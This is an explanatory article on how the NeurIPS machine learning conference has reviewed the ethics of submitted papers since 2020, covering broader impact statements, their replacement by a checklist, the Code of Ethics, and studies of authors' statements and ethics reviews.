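# Ethics review at the NeurIPS conference since 2020

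## What did NeurIPS introduce in 2020, and why?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held every December, is one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning. Researchers in the field regard a paper there much as other scientists regard an article in a leading journal. In 2020 the organisers began requiring every author to write a broader impact statement on the good and bad effects that the work might have on society. They also set up an ethics review. If a submission's regular reviewers had ethical concerns, a second group of reviewers could examine it for those concerns alone. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) wrote in *AI Ethics Statements* that the required statement "broke new ground", but a checklist replaced it in 2021. The ethics review continued, and since 2023 it has been based on a written Code of Ethics.

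In NeurIPS's ordinary review process in 2020, each technical reviewer read four to six submissions, scored them from 1 to 10 and commented on their strengths and errors. Authors then had a week to respond. An area chair, who oversaw around 20 submissions, led a discussion among the reviewers and wrote a recommendation with reasons. According to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), senior area chairs, each responsible for about seven area chairs, then compared the recommendations and discussed them with the program chairs, who made the final decisions. Reviewers and area chairs did not know who had written the papers, and judged them on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity.

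### The 2018 proposal

In March 2018, the ACM Future of Computing Academy published a blog post that proposed using peer review to make researchers think about harm. The academy was a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues released the same text as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*, in 2021.

Hecht and colleagues complained that computer scientists routinely justify papers and grant proposals by the good the work will do, but rarely mention possible harms, even those that newspapers cover heavily, such as lost privacy, lost jobs, faked video, and crowdworkers paid less than the minimum wage. They compared this to a medical literature that reports the benefits of a treatment and leaves out the side effects.

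The group's remedy was for reviewers to insist that authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Since authors already list the benefits, in practice this means asking for the harms. The group wanted authors to support each expected effect with citations, from outside computing if necessary, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper beside "Limitations". As a rough first threshold for "reasonable", it suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage.

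Hecht and colleagues gave the example of a proposal for robots that care for older people at home. It would normally promise lower costs and less tedious work. Under their rule, it would also have to discuss the more than one million people who work in home healthcare in the United States, or reviewers would reject it. Hecht and colleagues expected that authors who had to write about harms would start to design systems to avoid them, read more social science and support policies that limit the damage. They called this a hypothesis and offered no data for it.

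The group was much more lenient about the harm itself. It argued that conferences, including NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, should publish a paper even if the reviewers and its own authors agree that it will do more harm than good. The community should instead hold a record of such projects against a researcher when deciding on jobs and promotions. The group was stricter about grants, because it thought taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. Under its proposal, a paper could be rejected for not disclosing a harm but not for the harm itself, which is nearly the opposite of the rule NeurIPS adopted two years later.

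### The rules for authors and reviewers

In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs required a statement of each work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and asked authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) explains the motive by quoting the organisers' view that a field with a growing influence on society had to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications.

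In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) allowed anyone whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application in view, to write that the broader impact discussion was not applicable. It supplied a sentence for them to use, and gave everyone else a template with gaps for the work's potential positive impact, the reasons it may have some negative consequences, and so on. Templates like these encourage boilerplate, which Hecht and colleagues had warned against, though they also thought it would be better than silence.

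NeurIPS referred authors to the 2018 proposal, one example paper, and a guide by researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, for fuller advice. In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues described their suggestions as unofficial. They hoped that practice in writing the statements would teach machine learning researchers something about technology governance and bring them closer to policymakers. Five of the guide's seven authors also co-wrote the paper by Prunkl and colleagues, who listed the lack of established good practice among the requirement's main problems. Prunkl and colleagues saw a dilemma for anyone writing guidance, since detailed instructions tend to produce boilerplate and sparse ones produce poor statements.

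The plan seems to have changed during the spring. In February 2020 Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect authors' anonymity, and that ordinary reviewers would assess only technical contributions. The published rules required authors to include the statement in the version sent for review, and reviewers to say whether it was adequate. Littman may instead have described the original plan wrongly.

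In the 2020 call for papers, the NeurIPS program chairs reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical reasons related to the research, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". However, NeurIPS said in its list of questions for authors that it could not reject a submission solely because of what they wrote in the broader impact section.

Reviewers assessed a paper's broader impact statement separately from the ethics of the work itself. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), a technical reviewer first recorded whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or partially). The reviewer then recorded whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns and, if it did, briefly explained why. NeurIPS gave two kinds of example: methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, and those whose primary purpose is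 harm or injury. Only the answer about ethical concerns could lead to an ethics review, and NeurIPS told reviewers to keep that answer out of their overall score. A poor impact statement was therefore not enough to get harmless work rejected, and the chairs could still reject work they judged unethical even if its statement was good.

Prunkl and colleagues report the rule about statements in one paragraph and the year's rejections on ethical grounds in the next, so a reader who stops after the first could well conclude that such rejections were ruled out. Judging a paper's statement and judging its ethics did overlap at one point, when the chairs made the acceptance of some flagged papers conditional on a better statement.

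### The pilot, step by step

The program chairs appointed an ethics advisor, Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind, and invited 22 ethics reviewers with backgrounds in AI policy, fairness and transparency, and the ethics of machine learning. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces the chairs' account of what followed.

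A submission went to the ethics reviewers only if a technical reviewer raised an ethics flag, the area chair shared the concern, and the paper had strong technical reviews. The last condition spared the ethics reviewers from spending time on papers that would be rejected anyway. After they gave their assessments, the technical reviewers, area chair, senior area chair and program chairs all took part in the decision to reject. In the chairs' account, the ethics reviewers look more like expert advisers than they did in February, when Littman announced something like a veto for them by saying that acceptance of a flagged paper would depend on their positive assessment.

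Thirteen papers went through the process. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that the area chair check the authors' changes in the final version. Some of the seven needed a thoroughly revised broader impact statement that discussed risks and ways to reduce them more clearly. Others needed changes to the work, such as removing a problematic dataset. Authors had about four weeks to make the changes, from the decisions in late September to the deadline of 22 October. The remaining two papers presumably went through without conditions, though the chairs did not report the outcome in their summary.

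Ethics review affected few submissions in 2020. *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a researcher's blog post from the week of the decisions, gives 9,454 submissions and 1,900 acceptances. By those figures, about 0.14% of submissions had an ethics review and about 0.04% were rejected because of it. Prunkl and colleagues put the number of submissions at over 11,000, perhaps because they counted differently, but using their figure barely changes these percentages.

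Accepted papers may be a better basis for comparison than all submissions, because four in five submissions were rejected anyway and only technically strong papers could reach the ethics reviewers. The thirteen papers that reached them equal about 0.7% of the 1,900 accepted. Eleven of the thirteen were rejected or given conditions. The count excludes flagged papers with weak technical reviews, so it doesn't show how often technical reviewers raised a concern.

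Published accounts do not name any of the four rejected papers. Fortnow gives only the totals, as do Prunkl and colleagues and VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020). The conference's rules partly explain this, because NeurIPS promised in its call for papers to publish the reviews of accepted submissions but made no such promise for rejected ones. This anonymity protects authors from a public verdict that their work was unethical, but it also prevents outsiders from checking any of the four decisions.

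### The first objections and the replies

The argument began within days of the call for papers, and at first it was mostly about whether authors were the right people to predict their work's effects on society. VentureBeat reported that Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Grosse preferred to leave social impact to researchers who specialise in it. In the LessWrong thread under Ofer (2020), *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, David Kristoffersson pointed out that machine learning researchers have no training in analysing social consequences and that without guidance they would think of wildly different things. Another commenter, Gordon Worley, expected some filler text but still counted the rule as a small win.

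Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, thought that leaving the matter to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that companies are so involved in the field that a method can go from paper to product very quickly, so its creators should stop and think about its use. Joe Redmon, who had created a widely used system for recognising objects in images, had already given up computer vision research over its possible dangers. He said that almost no work on facial recognition would be published if authors took the question seriously.

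Hecht and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2018. They replied that authors already make uncertain predictions whenever they promise a benefit, and that the new rule only requires them to predict harms too. They added that many harms are not hard to foresee. For example, the effect of driverless cars on jobs had been obvious for years. This answers the charge of unfairness well. It is a weaker answer to the worry about competence, because making loose claims about benefits does not show that researchers can make sound ones about harms.

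The little evidence available in 2020 favoured the sceptics. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Britain, where a public research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment and none about future effects on society; most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which suggests that the task is hard to do alone but not hopeless. Prunkl and colleagues therefore recommend a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. They also argue, plausibly, that technical researchers are well placed to foresee possible applications and technical failures, but much less so to trace their effects on society.

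On 12 December 2020, the conference held a day-long workshop on the dispute, "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research". The organisers built their programme around both the objection about expertise and the view that the new rules were a crucial first step (AI Broader Impacts Workshop, 2020). They invited proposals for moving ethical review to earlier stages, such as funding, and for giving a say to the people whom research might harm. Gabriel, who had advised on the pilot, and Hecht, the lead author of the proposal behind it, sat on the same panel about peer review. The nonprofit Partnership on AI, which co-hosted the day, explained in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that it chose long panels because social media had not led to productive disagreement.

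*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020), one of the 15 papers at the workshop, shows that even a familiar system such as search can cause a wide range of harms. It can demean people, distress them, deprive them of opportunities or contribute to physical harm, and the person harmed may be someone who appears in the results but has never used the system. This range counts against Hecht and colleagues' confidence that authors can foresee a good share of the effects. Their threshold of media coverage would catch only the harms that journalists have already noticed.

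By then the rejections had started a second dispute, about ideological bias. One critic on Twitter found them alarming and asked how anyone could guard against such bias in ethics reviews. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, answered that people like him lacked the humility to admit that they had no skills in qualitative work. The exchange appears in *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers* (2020), an anonymous repost of a news item. Her reply may be fair to the critic, but she did not explain how to guard against bias.

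Fortnow's version of the worry is more careful. He could think of legitimate reasons for the four rejections, such as a breach of professional ethics or results built on biased data. But he could not say what criteria the chairs had used without seeing the process, and he saw a fine line between such reasons and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its question or its outcome. The chairs could point to the number of people involved in each decision and to the ethics reviewers' assessments, whose quality they were very happy with. Having many readers per paper makes a careless verdict less likely, but another group of readers could still have reached a different one.

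Older review systems gave grounds for concern. Prunkl and colleagues cite studies in which institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects before it starts, varied widely in their judgements, even though they have a much narrower question to answer. They also describe a paper on internet censorship submitted to the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test websites. The field had no agreed norm for the committee to apply, and after long debate it published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

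NeurIPS also differed from review boards in that it assessed finished work rather than plans, so it could ask researchers to remove a dataset but could not change which question they had chosen. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported impact statements and wanted other conferences to adopt them, but only if researchers considered the impact before a project began. Otherwise, it warned, the statement would become one more "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. A June deadline can affect what people decide to work on the previous autumn only if they remember the requirement from the year before. Prunkl and colleagues doubted that NeurIPS had decided whether it wanted to influence that choice. The organisers had not made clear whether the statements should raise awareness, anticipate harms, or help to catch unethical research, and each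 aim would need a different test of success.

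## What did authors write about harms, and why did a checklist replace the statements?

NeurIPS published the broader impact statements with the 2020 papers, so outsiders could study them. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

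About 10% of papers in effect opted out. Ashurst and colleagues reached this figure by assuming that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, then sorting the 361 shorter statements by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous. Some authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real-world applications, and one group wrote that its method "brings risk" without explaining how. The researchers counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185. The rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and about 11% if they had counted all of them. The 60-word cut-off may matter more, since an author can easily take 70 words to explain why the question does not apply.

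Whether a paper opted out of writing a statement depended mostly on its subject. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Very theoretical work was exempt, so the three quarters of theory papers that included a real statement did more than was required.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" in each statement, leaving out negated ones. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones, and 1.3 words for strengths compared with 0.6 for limitations. They call this a crude proxy. It misses benefits described in other words, such as a claim that a method will help hospitals.

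For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos sorted passages from 300 randomly chosen statements by theme. They stopped at 300 because further statements added little new. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors mostly treated it as a technical merit. Bias came next (24%), then robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment, 6% mentioned jobs, and 6% mentioned the media, including misinformation.

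A paper on removing noise from images warned that failures might cause "biases" in later applications, but did not say whether this meant statistical error or discrimination. Many statements had several sentences on benefits and a short caveat at the end. One ended by noting that any reinforcement learning method, which trains a system by trial and error, could have military uses, and added, "Our work is no exception."

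Authors were even vaguer about what anyone should do. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 64% of statements referred to who might feel the effects, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. In about a fifth, authors recommended ways to make AI use safer or more effective. In just under a quarter, they said who should act, naming companies, practitioners, policymakers, other researchers or, occasionally, themselves.

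### Did the statements do any good?

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers through email lists, Slack channels and social media about how they wrote their statements. It received 50 replies, 37 from people who had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Of those 37, 31 had written the statement with their co-authors and no outside help, and a large majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the thinking it forced them to do was the most valuable part.

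Respondents also split 56% to 44% against "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement. In a random sample of 50 people, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, too large to show which side had the majority. This sample was not random, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. Abuhamad and Rheault acknowledge that they surveyed only a small part of the community. Their survey is good evidence that these attitudes existed, but it is a poor guide to how common they were. Its finding about time is somewhat firmer because the majority was so large and the statements were short, as one would expect if they took two hours or less to write.

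Prunkl and colleagues set out the case for and against such requirements before the full set of statements was available. In favour, they argued that early warnings from researchers would give policymakers more time to respond. Writing a statement might also make researchers reflect and eventually change what they work on. They argued that a large collection of statements would help coordination by showing where the field agrees about risks and where it needs help from other disciplines.

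But Prunkl and colleagues warned that statements might be uninformative or biased, and that if authors understated or omitted risks, they and their readers might feel safer than they should. They also warned that researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, had dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the proposal itself.

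Ashurst, who also co-wrote that paper, tested its lists against the 2020 statements with her colleagues and found some support for both sides. As evidence of reflection, they cite the 90% of papers that had a real statement and the GPT-3 paper, some of whose authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. On coordination, the statements show which harms the field already recognises, and the low counts for jobs and the environment suggest it may be paying those too little attention. But the statements were short and tilted towards benefits, and authors spent little time on them, all of which are signs of superficial compliance.

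False confidence is harder to test because it concerns what people believe after writing or reading a statement, but the survey hints at it. Almost 90% of the authors who replied did not know how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs was.

Nanayakkara and colleagues think that most authors wrote their statements near the end of a project, so 2020 was not a fair test of whether statements would change research. The statements did bring some benefits that were easier to get. Most authors gave some thought to consequences, and outsiders could see which consequences they recognised.

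### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the new program chairs called the statements and the ethics review "a huge step forward". They had read authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, listened to the December workshop and spoken to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that hostility to the requirement also contributed to the change.

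The chairs started from a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019, with questions about whether others could repeat an experiment. They widened it to cover ethics and societal impact, and put it in the paper template so that authors would see the questions early. They also wanted to burden authors as little as possible.

The first version, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), had 18 questions in five groups. Most were about ordinary good practice, such as stating assumptions, sharing code and reporting error bars. Several were about people, such as whether those whose data the authors used had consented and how much participants were paid. A single question replaced the broader impact statement: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" In the next line, authors confirmed that they had read the ethics review guidelines and that their paper conformed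 to them.

The new rules also meant that any discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts, but as Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors could use it for another experiment instead.

By 2026 the checklist had 16 numbered questions. In the template that NeurIPS (2026) supplies, authors answer yes, no or N/A to each and add a justification of one or two sentences. A paper without the checklist is rejected before review. The two questions closest to the old statement are these:

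- In question 9, authors state whether their research conforms, "in every respect, with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics". If they answer no, they should explain the special circumstances. N/A means that they have not reviewed the Code.
- In question 10, they state whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". N/A means that the work has no societal impact, and authors who answer no or N/A should explain why.

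Question 10 brings back the benefits, which the 2021 wording had left out, and comes with much more guidance than authors had in 2020. NeurIPS tells authors to report a harm if there is a direct path to it from their work. For instance, authors who improve image generators can reasonably mention faked pictures, but those with a general method for training neural networks need not. NeurIPS also tells authors to consider harms from misuse, from intended use that gives wrong results, and from intended use that works correctly.

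According to the NeurIPS main track handbook (2026), answering "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about possible harms. The stakes are still higher for question 9 than for question 10, because NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates the Code.

It is less clear how much NeurIPS wants authors to write. Under its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), submissions were "expected" to discuss negative impacts and, if there were any, how to reduce them. Under the 2026 handbook, authors should consider such impacts and "may" discuss them anywhere in the paper.

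### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Most authors stopped writing statements once they were allowed to. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) used a program to search the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact". They found statements in 768 papers (32.9%). The median statement in the main text was 113 words long, compared with their figure of 136 for the year before.

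The true share could be higher, because Liu and colleagues checked only twelve of the 1,566 papers the program had passed over. They found no discussion of societal impact in those twelve. But if one in five of the 1,566 papers did contain a discussion, a sample of twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time. The true share would then be about 46%, still less than half.

The page limit may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, gives authors an extra page for ethics, so a statement takes no space from the rest of the paper. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that only 37 of ISMIR's 133 papers (28%) used the page in 2024. The two fields differ, but the similar shares suggest that many authors will skip an optional statement even when they have room for it.

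Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the NeurIPS statements to see whether authors thought they could do anything about harms and accepted responsibility for them. Authors often placed the cause elsewhere. In 14% of statements they blamed malicious users, and in 18% they blamed use of the method outside its intended setting. Others blamed biased data. In about 8%, authors said that theoretical work has no societal impact, and in 36% they discussed benefits, although the instructions that year were about harms.

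Authors also left it to others to deal with harms. Some told practitioners to take care but gave little advice on how. Others left the matter to future work or to their whole subfield. One paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, stated that such methods have known problems with fairness and privacy and that its own method should add no new ones. This may well be true, but if every paper in a subfield says so, nobody has to solve those problems.

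Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. One of the five addressed the energy needed to train large models with an algorithm that needs less computation, which looks like a technical contribution the authors might have made anyway. Liu and colleagues worry that statements like these could backfire, because authors who explain at length that harms are beyond their control may become more convinced of it. Liu and colleagues do not test this idea.

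### What the ethics reviewers asked for

From 2021, outsiders could also read some of the ethics reviews. Liu and colleagues studied all 96 that were public, covering 50 papers. A review could fall into several of their categories or none:

| What the review contained | Reviews (of 96) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A question of policy, such as missing ethics approval | 21 | 21.9% |
| A wider ethical issue, such as bias or surveillance | 67 | 69.8% |
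| A comment that the issue affects the whole subfield | 14 | 14.6% |
| Advice to identify or discuss an issue | 49 | 51% |
| Advice to reduce a harm | 26 | 27.1% |
| Advice to add material | 64 | 66.7% |
| Advice to remove material | 6 | 6.3% |

The policy questions were usually about paperwork. One reviewer wanted more detail on the protocol for experiments with monkeys, and another asked whether an oversight board had approved a study with human subjects. The wider issues included a voice-conversion system that racists might use for harassment and datasets with a troubled history, such as 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn.

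Reviewers disagreed about whether authors should have to answer for problems shared by a whole subfield. One said that one paper's authors should not have to answer for the use of two established image datasets. Another was unimpressed by authors who defended the amount of data their method needed by saying, in effect, that every other approach needs as much. Authors could therefore get quite different advice about the same kind of problem.

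Most of the advice was easy to follow, since reviewers asked for additions ten times as often as for cuts. But one reviewer recommended that authors drop or replace experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. In another case, the authors agreed to replace the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, which they said they had chosen only because an earlier paper had used it.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they expressed some willingness to take up suggestions. Many also defended their work. In 15 replies they described its benefits, in 12 they narrowed the situations in which it should apply, and in 11 they corrected the reviewer.

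These replies probably make the process look more harmonious than it was. The authors were still waiting for a decision, so they had good reason to agree, and NeurIPS checked the promised changes only when it accepted a paper conditionally, which was rare. The sample is also skewed, because it includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but only those rejected papers whose authors chose to make the reviews public. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, and any dispute that helped get a paper rejected is likely to be among them.

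### Does anyone read the checklist?

Barnett and colleagues want NeurIPS to reconsider its approach. They object to a "long and tedious checklist that does not reach the readers" and argue that it leads researchers to think of ethics statements as bureaucracy. The point about readers was fair in 2021, when the chairs encouraged but did not require authors to include the checklist in accepted papers. But the 2026 rules require authors to put the completed checklist in the same PDF as the final paper, so anyone who downloads the paper has it.

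Readers may not get as far as the checklist. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) follow a typical layout and put it after the references and the technical appendices. Their whole justification for question 9 is "Our research complies with the code of ethics." For question 10, they say that the impacts of their own work are negligible and refer readers to the appendices for the impacts of the field. The rules allow both answers, but readers learn very little from the first. One paper cannot show how common such answers are.

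The criticism about bureaucracy is therefore stronger than the one about invisibility. Even supporters can describe the checklist as a matter of compliance. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a trial of an AI tool meant to help NeurIPS authors with the checklist, and presents the tool partly as a way to avoid mistakes that could lead to rejection.

But a compulsory statement in the main text can become just as formulaic. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires one, and Barnett and colleagues found it in 49 of 50 papers related to AI. Many of the statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the instructions and covered little beyond funding and participant recruitment.

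Barnett and colleagues nonetheless recommend that audio conferences require a separate ethics page, perhaps due a week before the paper, and show authors good examples from earlier years. Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of NeurIPS authors and their colleagues gives some support for providing examples, since 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most.

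## How is a paper flagged today, who judges it, and how far do the judges agree?

Unlike the checklist, which depends on authors being honest about their own work, the ethics review depends on somebody else noticing a problem, usually one of the paper's technical reviewers or its area chair. Under the 2026 main track handbook, either can flag a submission that may violate the Code of Ethics, and NeurIPS asks area chairs to make sure any questionable paper is flagged. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper.

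Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, reviewers should flag a paper only if it seems to raise an issue under the Code and they are not confident that they can judge the issue's severity or suggest a remedy. For example, a reviewer should flag a paper if they suspect that its dataset for testing child-safety guardrails lacks proper access controls but don't know the usual practice in that field. They don't need to flag a benchmark built from unfiltered news articles, some of them racist or misogynist, if they can explain the problem and how to fix it.

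This makes the flag a request for help and saves ethics reviewers' time. But two reviewers who see the same problem may now disagree about whether to flag a paper only because one is more confident. The number of flags therefore partly measures how unsure reviewers are.

In 2026, technical reviews were due by 25 June, and the main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July, had five days to write a first response, and could discuss the paper with reviewers until 3 August. The reviewers and area chair then discussed it without the authors for a week, and NeurIPS announced decisions on 24 September. Some ethics reviewers were on call for late requests until 13 August. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to answer late reviews, but there is no set period for this in the timetable.

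Authors cannot upload a revised paper during this time and can only describe what they would change, so the people judging the paper have to decide how much to trust the promised changes.

Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, a flag is a claim that an ethical concern exists, and the ethics reviewer should "validate or disprove" it. The reviewer should also look for concerns that nobody flagged, judge whether the authors have done enough about the risks, and suggest further measures where they would help. Authors need not remove a risk completely. Reviewers should also consider whether a concern depends on cultural context and may not apply worldwide.

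Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", whatever its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) limits such rejections to gross violations of the Code and says that authors whose papers were rejected in the past received substantial guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

Ethical concerns can also lower a paper's ordinary review scores, and so contribute to its rejection without anyone recording the rejection as ethical. In 2020, NeurIPS told technical reviewers to keep ethical concerns out of the score. On its 2026 review form, it reserves the two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and lists such considerations as one possible reason for the lowest score.

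Authors and ethics reviewers generally do not know each other's names, and NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. It publishes the technical reviews of every accepted paper but lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects authors from embarrassment, but anyone repeating Liu and colleagues' study of the 2021 ethics reviews would now have to rely on the reviews that authors chose to publish.

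### The people who run it

The ethics review chairs recruit the ethics reviewers and advise the program chairs on hard cases. Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel signed the 2026 call, and the conference website lists a third chair, from Princeton University (NeurIPS, 2026). Hyland also served in 2025, with Jiahao Chen of New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard, according to NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* page. Chen had been a chair since 2023.

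Anyone can volunteer as an ethics reviewer through an online form, and each reviewer takes up to five papers. NeurIPS used to rely on invitations. In 2022 the chairs invited 328 people, and 128 agreed. In 2023 they also put out an open call, and 396 people signed up.

### The Code of Ethics

NeurIPS released a provisional Code in 2022 and adopted the Code of Ethics, which has three main parts, in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, the chairs of the committee responsible, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), described it as an initial version that would change with the field.

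The first part covers harm done in the course of research. NeurIPS requires researchers to pay participants appropriately and crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. Researchers who study people must go through their institution's usual review process, such as an institutional review board, or an informal equivalent if there is none. Authors who build a dataset about real people should ask those people for consent or explain why they could not. Authors should not use datasets withdrawn by their creators, except to audit or criticise them.

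The second part covers harm to society, including injury, security failures, discrimination, surveillance, deception, environmental damage and violations of human rights. The third suggests ways to reduce harm, such as documenting data and models, protecting personal information, controlling access to risky models, and telling a system's owner about a security flaw before publishing it.

NeurIPS forbids very little outright in the second part. It does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. It also says surveillance should not be used to predict race, gender or sexuality, and strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people their rights. For most other harms, authors need only consider the risk or tell readers about it.

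The weapons rule is narrow. Researchers can publish a better general method for tracking objects, even if armies will use it, as long as the main aim is not to kill people more effectively. The rule about illegal activity could be much broader, since laws differ between countries and NeurIPS does not say whose law counts. NeurIPS makes some allowance for bad laws by asking authors for more information if they could not comply with a law because of human rights violations.

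An ethics reviewer can object to a missing consent procedure with more confidence than to a method's possible effects on society, because the rules on conduct are firmer. Whether a researcher paid the minimum wage has a yes-or-no answer, but it is hard to prove that someone failed to consider a risk.

Plagiarism and fraud come under a separate set of rules, the *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct*, which also covers harassment and disruptive behaviour. Organisers can warn offenders, expel them, bar them from future conferences or report them to their employers.

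The penalties for violating the Code of Ethics are less clear. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS lists possible sanctions such as revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions. But in its call for ethics reviewers, it says ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The list of sanctions refers to "colluding parties" and closely matches the handbook's penalties for collusion between authors and reviewers, so NeurIPS may have copied it from there.

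### What the 2021 review found

The fullest figures come from 2021, when NeurIPS first ran the process at scale. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs wanted to educate authors as well as catch problems, so they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. In the 2020 pilot, ethics reviewers had seen only papers with strong technical reviews.

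The chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers and used an algorithm to match them to papers by expertise. They aimed for two reviewers per paper, but while 202 papers had two ethics reviews, 48 had only one. The reviewers' expertise did not match the issues flagged very well. Of the 105, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, which came up in 34 flagged papers, but only 13 had expertise in legal compliance, which came up in 28.

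Technical reviewers most often flagged harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). Some of the problems, such as voice conversion and withdrawn datasets, were similar to those Liu and colleagues found in the public reviews. Bengio and colleagues also describe text and face generators that people could use for misinformation, facial recognition that might be used for surveillance, poor treatment of crowdworkers, and cases where authors published attacks on publicly used systems without properly warning the organisation concerned.

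Ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion, but some wanted new experiments or limits on who could obtain the data. The chairs made acceptance conditional on changes for eight papers and eventually accepted all eight.

The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. By this account, the paper might have been conditionally accepted if the authors had had another six months. The chairs also added the new Datasets and Benchmarks track to the process late, flagged ten of its papers, and rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

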